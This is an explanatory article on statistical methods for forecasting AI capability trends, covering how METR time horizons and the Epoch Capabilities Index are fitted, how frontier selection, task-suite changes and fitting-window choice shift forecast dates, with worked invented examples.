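# Break-point detection and outlier handling in AI capability trend forecasting

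## How a trend line becomes a forecast date

AI capability trend forecasting estimates when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. The forecaster collects scores for the best models released so far, fits a curve to those scores against release date, and extends the curve until it meets a chosen target. These forecasts matter outside research. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the speed of AI progress as a question underlying large investments and policy debates over AI infrastructure.

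Forecasters usually fit a straight line to past results, then divide the remaining gap to a target by the line's slope to get a date. They disagree mostly about what goes into the fit. Break-point detection and outlier handling can each move the forecast by years. The first is the statistical search for dates when a trend changed, and the second is deciding what to do with a single result far from the rest.

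### Two measures of capability

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The tasks ran from picking out a shell script by its file name (three seconds) to speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-chip code (eight hours), and a few took longer still. Skilled professionals did most of them against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length, t. Each model then attempted each task about eight times. A logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, relates the model's chance of success p to the task's length:

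p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so the fitted h is the time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. These horizons measure the difficulty of the work, not how long a model can run, since AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also differ between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

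The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from existing benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and outside evaluators run on models. Epoch AI says models tend to exhaust a single benchmark within one to three years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) joined many benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then fitted these values together so that σ(α(C − D)) matched 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks as closely as possible. Models tested on both an easier and a harder benchmark make it possible to place the two on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly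 to one doubling of the time horizon. Each refit uses all the data, so new models' results can change an old model's score.

Forecasters plot time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The horizon grew about 3,300-fold from GPT-2 to o3, so on an ordinary axis the early models would all lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, doubling at regular intervals appears as a straight line, and an error bar of a factor of two either way covers the same distance above the point as below it. The straightness of the trend is a finding rather than a product of the method, since, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR estimates horizons without using release dates.

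In the same paper, Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the logarithmic axis. ECI scores can be plotted without taking a logarithm because they already behave like one. Ho and colleagues found that they explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

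### From slope to date

Write t from here on for a model's release date and y for its score, meaning the logarithm of its time horizon or its ECI value. The trend line is

y = a + bt

where b is the slope, the gain per year, and a is the level of the line at the date counted as zero. Each model has a residual, the vertical gap between its actual score and the line. Ordinary least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. The solution for the slope is

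b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

with t̄ and ȳ the average date and average score. Two properties of this formula matter for everything that follows. Squaring makes a residual twice as large count four times as much, so one stray model can dominate the fit. And the factor (tᵢ − t̄) gives the most pull to points at the two ends of the series. Statisticians call this pull leverage, and the newest model, the one everybody is arguing about, always has plenty of it.

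For a logarithmic series, log 2 divided by the slope b gives the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double at its fitted growth rate. Kwa and colleagues regressed log horizon on release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, or growth by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Their 95% interval of 166 to 240 days came from a bootstrap, which refits the trend on many resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimate varies.

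To date a target y\*, set the line equal to it and solve:

t\* = (y\* − a)/b

Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of 167 hours, one month of human work, partly because new employees begin to produce economic value after about that long. That is 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, reaching it would take 3.7 years, which gives a forecast date at the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate was mid-2029. Most of the difference arises because the paper's formula starts from the trend line, and o3 was above it. When a forecaster extends the trend from the latest record holder, whatever put that model above the line also makes the forecast date earlier.

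Measured from today, the wait is (y\* − y₀)/b, where y₀ is the present height of the line. It varies as 1/b, so a doubled slope halves the wait. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours. From 27 hours to 167 is 2.6 doublings. That is nine and a half months at the current pace and about eighteen at the old 207-day pace. (The comparison is rough, since the new figures rest on new and harder tasks.)

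An error in the slope shifts the forecast date more when the target is further away. Kwa and colleagues' interval for the doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. For a target one doubling away, the two ends give dates 74 days apart. Starting from o3, the dates are 16 months apart for a one-month horizon and two years apart for a horizon of a working year, about 2,000 hours. Underestimating the slope also shifts the date more than overestimating it by the same percentage. A slope 20% too low lengthens the wait by 25%, while one 20% too high shortens it by 17%.

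An error in the level of the whole series moves the forecast date much less than an error in the doubling time. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, each crossing date would be off by one doubling time, however distant the target. This helps because the level is less certain than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human completion times, reports that a systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 shifts crossing dates by a little over four months.

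### Slope change, level shift and outlier

A break is a date when the trend's parameters, a or b, change. After a slope change, the series grows at a different rate. In a level shift, it jumps once and then grows at its old rate. An outlier is a data point much further from the fitted trend than the usual scatter, and it does not change the underlying trend.

An invented series shows how much these differ. One record-setting model appears each year, and the first has a time horizon of one minute. In the steady version, the horizon doubles every year. The three variants share its first five points but reach 1,024 minutes, about 17 hours, in year 7.

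| Horizon in minutes | Yr 0 | Yr 1 | Yr 2 | Yr 3 | Yr 4 | Yr 5 | Yr 6 | Yr 7 | Trend in yr 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 68 hours |
| Slope change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 17,500 hours |
| Level shift | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 546 hours |
| Outlier | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 1,024 | 68 hours |

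With the slope change, the horizon doubles every six months from year 4 onwards, so its lead over the steady series grows from 8-fold in year 7 to 256-fold in year 12. The level shift is a one-time eightfold gain that keeps the series exactly three years ahead of the steady series. The outlier doesn't change the next five years. The latest model has the same score in all three cases, but the trend reaches the 167-hour target 1.6 years after year 7 with the slope change, 3.3 years after with the level shift and 6.3 years after with the outlier.

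Fitting one straight line through all eight points gives a wrong forecast for all three variants. For year 12, the forecast is about 1,250 hours in the slope-change variant, which is too low by a factor of 14. It is 3,500 hours in the level-shift variant and 390 in the outlier variant, each about six times too high. The line is steepest in the level-shift variant, although yearly growth there is the same before and after the jump.

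The invented series has no noise, and a reader can use years 5 and 6 to tell the variants apart. When the departure from the trend begins with the newest model, as in the outlier row, there are no later data points to help classify it. The outlier row could equally be the first year of a level shift or of a very sharp slope change.

### Why AI series are hard to fit

Capability trends are normally fitted to only ten to twenty points. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models, only seven of them from 2024 or 2025. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks in January, it counted 11 record-setting models with new estimates. Fitting a line with a break means estimating at least three or four parameters from that few points.

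The points are also unevenly spaced in time. METR's series includes only three models from before 2023 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), and the rest are from 2023 or later. The early three therefore have a lot of leverage over the long-run slope, but any fit that starts in 2023 or later excludes them.

Each score is also uncertain. The January update gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those; the other lengths were estimates. Near the top of the suite, small modelling choices can change the result a great deal. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7 when the analysis left out publicly available tasks. The horizon also fell, to 9 hours, when the analysis credited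 the model with success on every task under 15 minutes, even though this improved its record. With no failures on these easy tasks, the logistic curve could drop more steeply, and it crossed the 50% mark at a shorter task length.

All the models face the same tasks, so they share these errors. A suite that happens to be easy for its length raises every horizon together. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and regards the slope of the long-run trend as the more important number. Shared errors largely cancel out of the slope, but they also make the residuals dependent, and the textbook formulas for a slope's uncertainty assume independence. The errors no longer cancel if they grow with task length. Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that if METR has misjudged the length of its long tasks, it may also have misjudged the acceleration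 in 2025.

A forecaster working with such data has four decisions to make before the crossing-date formula is of any use:

- **Points.** Which models go into the fit? The usual answer is the frontier series: the scores, in date order, of models that beat every earlier model when they were released.
- **Window.** How far back should the data reach? METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 196 days for a fitting window that opens in 2019 and 89 days for one that opens in 2024.
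- **Break.** Does the trend change inside that window? Ho and colleagues' fit placed a break in April 2024, with nearly twice the slope afterwards.
- **Outlier.** Does a model far from the line stay in, drop out or count for less? The answer depends on the other three choices, because they determine where the line is.

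## Which models are counted as the frontier

Before fitting a trend, a forecaster has to turn a list of scores into a series. The frontier series is a running maximum, so it excludes every model that doesn't set a record. One reason to exclude these models is that developers release many small, cheap models not intended to be the best, and a weak score from one of them doesn't mean progress has slowed.

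The rule has side effects, as an invented example shows. Ten models come out, one per quarter, each with a true ability exactly one point higher than the last. Each test result contains an error, and the ten errors add up to zero.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 | 107 | 108 | 109 |
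| Error | 0 | −2 | +3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +2 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Measured score | 100 | 99 | 105 | 102 | 104 | 104 | 108 | 105 | 109 | 109 |
| Record | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Only four of the ten models set a record. Their errors average +1.5 points, because a lucky test result helps a model set a record. A line fitted to all ten scores reaches 120 points in quarter 20.6, close to the true answer of 21. A line fitted to the four records reaches 120 in quarter 18.8. Its slope of 1.05 points a quarter is nearly right, but the line is about 1.5 points too high.

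The fitted slope was accurate because the number of competitors stayed the same. With normally distributed errors, the higher score of two equally able models is on average 0.56 standard deviations above their true ability, and the highest of four is 1.03 above. If the early years have one serious contender per quarter and the later years have four, luck raises the record scores by about one standard deviation over the period, which adds to the fitted slope.

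A running maximum also never falls. If progress stopped and developers released 100 equally able models, test noise alone would produce about five records (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100), and the plateau would look like slow growth. Chance is clearly not the main cause of records in the real series. On METR's first task suite, 17 of 33 models set records, compared with about four expected by chance, although METR's preference for testing strong models raises the count.

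Counting only record-setting models also makes the errors depend on one another. The lucky score of 105 in quarter 3 kept the next three models out of the series, although all three were truly better. Setting the next record then took either a lot of real progress or some luck. Standard tests for a break assume that errors average zero and are independent. Neither assumption holds here, so a gap followed by a jump can appear by chance more or less often than the tests' nominal error rates imply.

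Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, set a real record, but its time horizon is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts it at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Much of its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.5, came from a handful of tasks. On four machine-learning research problems in METR's suite, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. METR thinks these results are legitimate, and Anthropic said that it had not trained on the tasks. If luck contributed, it was through which tasks the suite happened to contain. The suite already had few tasks at the frontier's level a year earlier. The critique *how to game the metr plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the time horizons of the best 2025 models.

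### Four ways to prepare the data

Epoch AI prepared each data set in four ways for *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) to check whether its conclusions depended on the choice. One was the running maximum, which it called "SOTA on release" (state of the art on release).

Another version of the series, "named releases", includes the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. It selects models by name before anyone looks at their scores, so lucky test results don't affect the selection and disappointing releases stay in. However, this makes the data depend on how companies name their models, and it omits record scores from other developers. For example, it would leave out xAI's Grok 4, which scored 109 minutes on METR's first suite in the summer of 2025, ahead of o3's 94.

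The "daily max" assigns every calendar day the best score available on that day. This keeps a burst of small records from dominating the fit. In the plain frontier series, five minor records in two months outweigh one model that led for half a year, but with daily values the half-year counts three times as much as the two months. The added data points contain no new information, yet they shrink the textbook standard error. The invented series above would grow from four records to about 820 daily values, and the standard error of its slope would fall from 0.25 points per quarter to 0.016.

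Carrying a score forward also makes the series lag, because the line stays flat between records. On average it trails the underlying trend by half the gain from one record to the next. If ability rises steadily by 12 points a year, the average lag is 3 points with a new record every six months and half a point with a new record every month. If developers switch from the slow schedule to the fast one, the series catches up by 2.5 points and seems to accelerate, although ability is rising no faster than before. "Daily interpolated" data avoid this by following a straight line from each record to the next, which is the reason Epoch AI gives for including them, but the value for a day between records then depends on a model that nobody had released yet.

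Both daily versions start from the record-setters, so they also include the lucky scores. Only using the named releases addresses this problem. Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held in all four versions, with three of its four capability measures speeding up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The acceleration therefore doesn't seem to result from how the models were picked.

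### When the task suite changes

All four versions take the scores themselves as given. In January 2026 METR changed the scores, by replacing its first task suite with one called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. METR then re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, including these:

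| Horizon in minutes | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fall inside the old 95% intervals, but they went down for older models and up for newer ones. The horizon now doubles 6.5 times between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, instead of 5.7, over the same 32 months. METR's fitted doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves did not change.

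The new figure is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this offers limited reassurance, because the interval reflects the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

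The first suite had 17 record-setters and the second has 11, partly because METR skipped models that were no longer available or had been far behind the frontier when they came out. Mixing scores from the two suites is therefore risky. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes on the first suite, a clear record over GPT-5's 138. METR did not re-estimate its horizon on the second suite, and if its old score were compared with GPT-5's new score of 214, it would drop out of the frontier series.

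METR had to mix suites for the years before 2023. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so METR kept their old scores. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days either way, but METR notes that the new fit is slightly less linear. Mixing suites would have this effect, because GPT-3.5's score stayed the same while GPT-4's fell and GPT-5's rose. That made the trend flatter before GPT-4 and steeper after it, which also looks like a change in slope. Mixing suites enlarged the apparent break but did not create it, since growth after 2023 was already faster than the long-run trend on the first suite. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, treated the faster estimates as the most relevant news and put current growth at about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024.

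At the same time, METR switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, the switch lowered o3's time horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR compared five models task by task and found a statistically significant difference for two, GPT-4o and o3, both of which had done better under Vivaria. METR attributes a relatively small share of the overall revision to the software change.

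A correction in March 2026 had the opposite effect. METR's fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every success curve too shallow, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and changed those of older models less.

METR added the last model on its Time Horizon 1.1 chart, Claude Mythos, in May 2026. The November update uses tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues report robustness checks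 and fit diagnostics alongside the new horizons. Their doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between the Time Horizon 1.1 figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so the new suite shows no obvious further speed-up.

Nguyen and Fithian argue that difficulty for AI may not keep rising in step with the logarithm of human time for tasks longer than those in the old suite. If difficulty levels off over some range of task lengths, a small improvement in the models will make their horizons jump across that range. They found such a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and allowing for it in the fit moved some models' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

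### Errors in the human task times

Each horizon also depends on how long people took to do the tasks, and METR's fit treats those times as exact, though they are rough. METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian report, and used an expert's estimate instead. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an earlier reanalysis, also treated the human times as known and warned that this made its uncertainty ranges too narrow, perhaps seriously so.

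In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, allowing for failed human attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that nobody had completed. The intervals around the horizons widened by only 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. The doubling time still changed by less than 10%.

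Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope much, and two candidates would change it in opposite directions. One is that METR's figures for the longest tasks are probably too high, because the largest values in any noisy list tend to be overestimates, for the same reason that record scores do. METR's rough correction for this lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. A 30% cut would remove about half a doubling from the 7.7 between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, lengthening the doubling time by about 7%.

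ErnestScribbler could not test the other candidate, a possible bias in how METR's tasks were assigned. If harder tasks went to more skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short. Recent horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

### A possible shared artefact

The ECI and the time horizon both speed up in 2024. Both may have done so because newer tests suit newer models, so one speedup doesn't necessarily confirm the other.

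Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These are the strengths of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and arrived at about the same time. As such benchmarks make up more of the ECI, its single scale of general capability gives more weight to what these models do best, and their scores rise faster than they would on a fixed mix of tests. The fitted slopes are consistent with this, since benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones.

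METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite also combines two groups of tasks, 66 very short ones (most of them a single step) and 162 longer ones. Suppose a model improves from getting 90% of steps right to 95%. Its success rate rises from 90% to 95% on a one-step task, and from 12% to 36% on a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row. In log-odds, the unit used for the success curves, the second gain is almost twice the first (1.40 against 0.75). Steady improvement could therefore look slow while the frontier is passing through the short tasks and faster once it reaches the long ones.

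WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, offers a partial test of the objection because it is a single benchmark with no such join. Epoch AI found no acceleration on it, as the objection would predict. Epoch AI instead attributes this result to developers' recent training, which has not concentrated on WeirdML's conditions of only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could easily go undetected.

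*WeirdML Time Horizons* converted the same benchmark into task lengths and found that the horizon doubled every 4.8 months from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Opus 4.6. METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, or about 4.3 months. WeirdML therefore supports a pace close to the fast recent one, but it doesn't show a slower pace before it.

Nguyen and Fithian's results answer part of the objection. They estimated each model's ability while letting task difficulty depart from a straight-line relation with log human time, and after rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons. A distorted conversion from minutes to difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the bend. But they assumed that every task separates strong and weak models equally sharply, which is the point in dispute. Epoch AI's mathematics index, the third of its measures to accelerate, doesn't settle the matter either,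 because it also combines an older benchmark with newer, harder ones.

The two sides partly agree. Epoch AI cautions that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can train on them directly, and that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The objection is also consistent with models having improved quickly on long coding tasks.

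On either view, the recent slope is the better guide for forecasting such tasks, because it measures how fast the frontier moves through that part of the scale. The views differ over what comes next. If the bend came from joining easier tests to harder ones, there is no reason to expect growth to keep accelerating, and the measured pace could change again at the next join, such as METR's November suite. Scoring the same models on the old and new tasks, as METR did in January, would show how much of any change came from the tasks.

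## How far back the fit should reach

METR's January 2026 doubling time drops from 196.5 days to 88.6 when the fit begins in 2024 instead of 2019. A long fitting window gives a precise estimate of the pace because it covers more models and years, but that pace may have ended. A short window measures the recent pace from a handful of models, so chance has a large effect on the estimate.

### What a short window costs

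Suppose each score is the true trend plus an independent error e with standard deviation σ (here a measure of scatter, not the S-shaped function that defines the time horizon). Substituting yᵢ = a + btᵢ + eᵢ into the least-squares formula gives

estimated slope = b + Σ(tᵢ − t̄)eᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The second term is the error in the slope. Its variance is

Var = σ² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

When the points are evenly spaced over a window of L years, their average squared distance from the middle is about L²/12. With r models a year there are rL points, so the sum is about rL³/12 and

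Var ≈ 12σ² / (rL³)

The variance of the estimated slope falls with the cube of the window's length. Halving the window halves the number of points and cuts their average squared distance from the mean date to a quarter, so the variance becomes eight times as large and the standard error 2.8 times. The shorter window would give the same precision only if developers released record-setting models eight times as often.

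An invented series has four models a year, steady growth of three doublings a year (a doubling time of 122 days) and a typical residual of half a doubling. The slope's standard error is 0.06 doublings a year with a six-year window, 0.17 with three years and 0.48 with eighteen months. A range of two standard errors either side of the true slope gives doubling times of 117 to 127 days for the six-year window and 92 to 179 days for the eighteen-month one. Chance alone can therefore make one short fit show growth twice as fast as another.

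Models in real series are unevenly spaced in time, and a few old ones can account for most of the precision of the slope estimate. Suppose eleven models come out, three in years 0, 1 and 3 and eight evenly spaced from year 4 to year 7, which is roughly the pattern of METR's data. The two oldest account for 60% of Σ(t − t̄)². Dropping the three early models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in METR's series) makes the slope's standard error about two and a half times as large.

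METR's published intervals show the same effect more mildly. On the first suite, the 95% interval for the doubling time was 162 to 223 days using data from 2019 on, and 129 to 211 days using data from 2023 on. Converted to doublings per year, the second interval is 1.8 times as wide. Both intervals come from resampling tasks and attempts but not models, so they leave out the scatter of models around the line (σ in the formula). This matters most for short windows. METR gave no interval for the fit to data from 2024 on.

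### What a long window costs

If growth speeds up partway through the window, a single line gives a slope between the old rate and the new one, so a long fit can hide almost all of a recent acceleration. With evenly spaced data, and the new rate covering the last fraction f of the window, the fitted slope includes f²(3 − 2f) of the change in rate. That is half the change when the new rate covers half the window, but only 16% when it covers a quarter.

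The table continues the invented series, but in this version growth rose from two to three doublings a year exactly eighteen months ago. The last column combines the bias and the standard error as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Window | Average fitted slope | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 3.00 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 years | 2.84 | −0.16 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
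| 3 years | 2.50 | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 6 years | 2.16 | −0.84 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The best window here begins six months before the change. Including those six months pulls the slope slightly towards the old rate but reduces the noise by more, so the total error falls by over a quarter. The best window would be about 2.5 years long if growth had risen by only half a doubling a year, and about 1.8 years if it had risen by two doublings a year.

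### Using data from before the break

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, proved a general version of this result for regressions whose coefficients change once. The standard practice was to find the break and discard everything before it. They asked instead which starting point gives the smallest mean squared error in forecasting the next observation, and split that error into three parts:

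mean squared forecast error = σ₂²(1 + B + E)

Here σ₂² is the variance of the noise after the break. The 1 stands for the noise in the next observation, which no choice of window can reduce. B is the squared bias from using old data, and it never falls as the window lengthens. E is the error from estimating the coefficients with limited data. It never rises as the window lengthens, as long as the old data are no noisier than the new.

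The best share of pre-break data to include is larger when the break is small, when noise increased at the break, and when few observations have arrived since. If the old data were much noisier, or the break was very large, the forecaster should use only post-break data. Capability series usually have few observations after a break. It is less clear whether their noise increased, since the oldest time horizons come from very short tasks and the newest from a few long ones with rough human timings.

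The proof assumes that the errors are independent of each other and unrelated to the explanatory variable, here the release date. The frontier series fits neither assumption well, because a model that sets a record by luck keeps the next few models out of the series. The formula also applies to a forecast one step ahead, where unavoidable noise is often the largest part of the error. For a target three years away, a slope error of 0.35 doublings a year grows to about one doubling, twice the typical residual in the invented series. The choice of window therefore matters far more in AI forecasting than in forecasting next quarter's inflation.

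In practice nobody knows the date or size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann considered several ways to proceed:

- **Trade-off window.** The forecaster estimates the break's date and size, puts them into the error formula and picks the starting point that minimises it. This inherits any mistake in the estimated break.
- **Cross-validation.** The forecaster sets aside the last few observations and predicts each of them from earlier data, using every possible starting point. The starting point with the smallest average squared error supplies the window for the real forecast.
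- **Weighted average.** The forecaster runs the same test but keeps all the windows, and gives each one's forecast a weight proportional to the inverse of its average squared error.
- **Pooling.** Every window's forecast gets the same weight, so no test is necessary.

They expected a single cross-validated window to work well when the break is large and clear, and combinations to do better when it is small. For all of these methods, they recommended a window of at least two to three observations per unknown parameter. A straight line has two parameters, so the minimum is four to six models.

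Cross-validation needs more data than capability series have. With eleven record-setting models, a minimum window of five and the last three models held back, only four starting points remain, each tested on three predictions. If growth changed within the last seven models, all four windows include data from before the change at the first prediction. The test can still rule out a very bad window, but it can't reliably distinguish between two plausible ones.

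### Discounting and averaging

Exponential discounting avoids a hard starting date. The forecaster keeps every model in the fit but multiplies its squared residual by a weight that halves each time the model's age increases by a fixed period. With a half-life of six months, a two-year-old model gets one-sixteenth the weight of a new one.

Discounting older data does not remove the trade-off. For dense, evenly spaced data with a long history, a six-month half-life gives the slope the same standard error as an ordinary window of about 2.6 years. If growth changed eighteen months ago, the discounted slope reflects 62% of the change and the ordinary window's slope 61%. Discounting does stop the estimate from jumping when an influential old model drops out of the window. But the forecaster still has to choose the half-life, just as they had to choose the starting date, and Pesaran and Pick (2010),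 in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, warn that the method's performance depends crucially on that choice.

Pesaran and Pick studied averaging more closely, in a series that grows by a steady amount plus noise until the steady amount changes once. A forecaster predicts the next step by averaging the most recent steps. If the sample has T steps, the forecaster uses the latest fraction w of them, and the change happened a fraction b from the end, then for w larger than b

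error = 1 + λ²((w − b)/w)² + 1/(Tw)

in units of the noise variance, where λ is the size of the change divided by the noise's standard deviation. The middle term is the squared bias, and the last term is the estimation error. The next table uses their exact results for 100 steps with the change ten steps from the end. The averaged forecast gives equal weight to every window from 10 to 100 steps.

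| Size of change (λ) | All 100 steps | Last 10 steps only | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.10 | 1.57 |

Averaging adds almost no error if growth never changed, and if growth did change, it removes part of the error that the change causes. The ten-step window is far more accurate after a large change, but only a forecaster who knows the date of the change can pick it. When Pesaran and Pick estimated the date from the data in simulations, averaging was more accurate than the post-break window for changes of up to 0.75 and less accurate at 1. They also tested the methods on weekly returns from 20 stock-index futures. Averaging had the lowest error overall, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

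These examples have ninety steps before the change and ten after it. METR's whole frontier series has only about ten points. The case for averaging still applies to METR's series, since a break is even harder to date with so few points, but the sizes of the gains in these examples do not.

### What the start year does to METR's forecast

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The 167-hour target is 5.0 doublings further on. Extending each of METR's three trends from that model gives these forecasts:

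| Data from | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours | Horizon on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 | 36 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 | 90 hours |

Changing only the start year of the fit moves the crossing date by 17 months. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 55%, while each of ErnestScribbler's changes to the human task times alters it by less than 10%. Averaging the three slopes, an approach similar to Pesaran and Pick's, gives a doubling time of 125 days, a crossing in August 2027 and a horizon of about 40 hours for November 2026.

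On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the best public models at up to 27 hours. That is 1.4 times the projection from the 2019 window, three-quarters of the projection from the 2023 window, and less than a third of the projection from the 2024 window.

Part of any gap may come from the new, harder tasks. METR could not have settled the matter on the old suite, because it considers measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable, and all three projections exceed that. When METR last changed suites, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. A shift of up to that size in either direction would put the new figure between 17 and 42 hours on the old scale. That range could favour either of the two slower trends, but not the fastest.

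The starting point, Opus 4.5's score, is also uncertain, because METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% cut to that score would lower the three projections to 15, 29 and 72 hours, and the middle one would nearly match the measurement.

A comparison within the new suite avoids mixing scales. Extrapolating back a year from 27 hours at the new suite's 110-day doubling time gives a frontier horizon of about 2.8 hours in November 2025, roughly half of Opus 4.5's score on the old suite. Either the new tasks produce lower horizons at the same ability, or Opus 4.5 was well above the trend. In both cases, the November 2026 result can look slow against a projection from Opus 4.5 even though the pace stayed fast.

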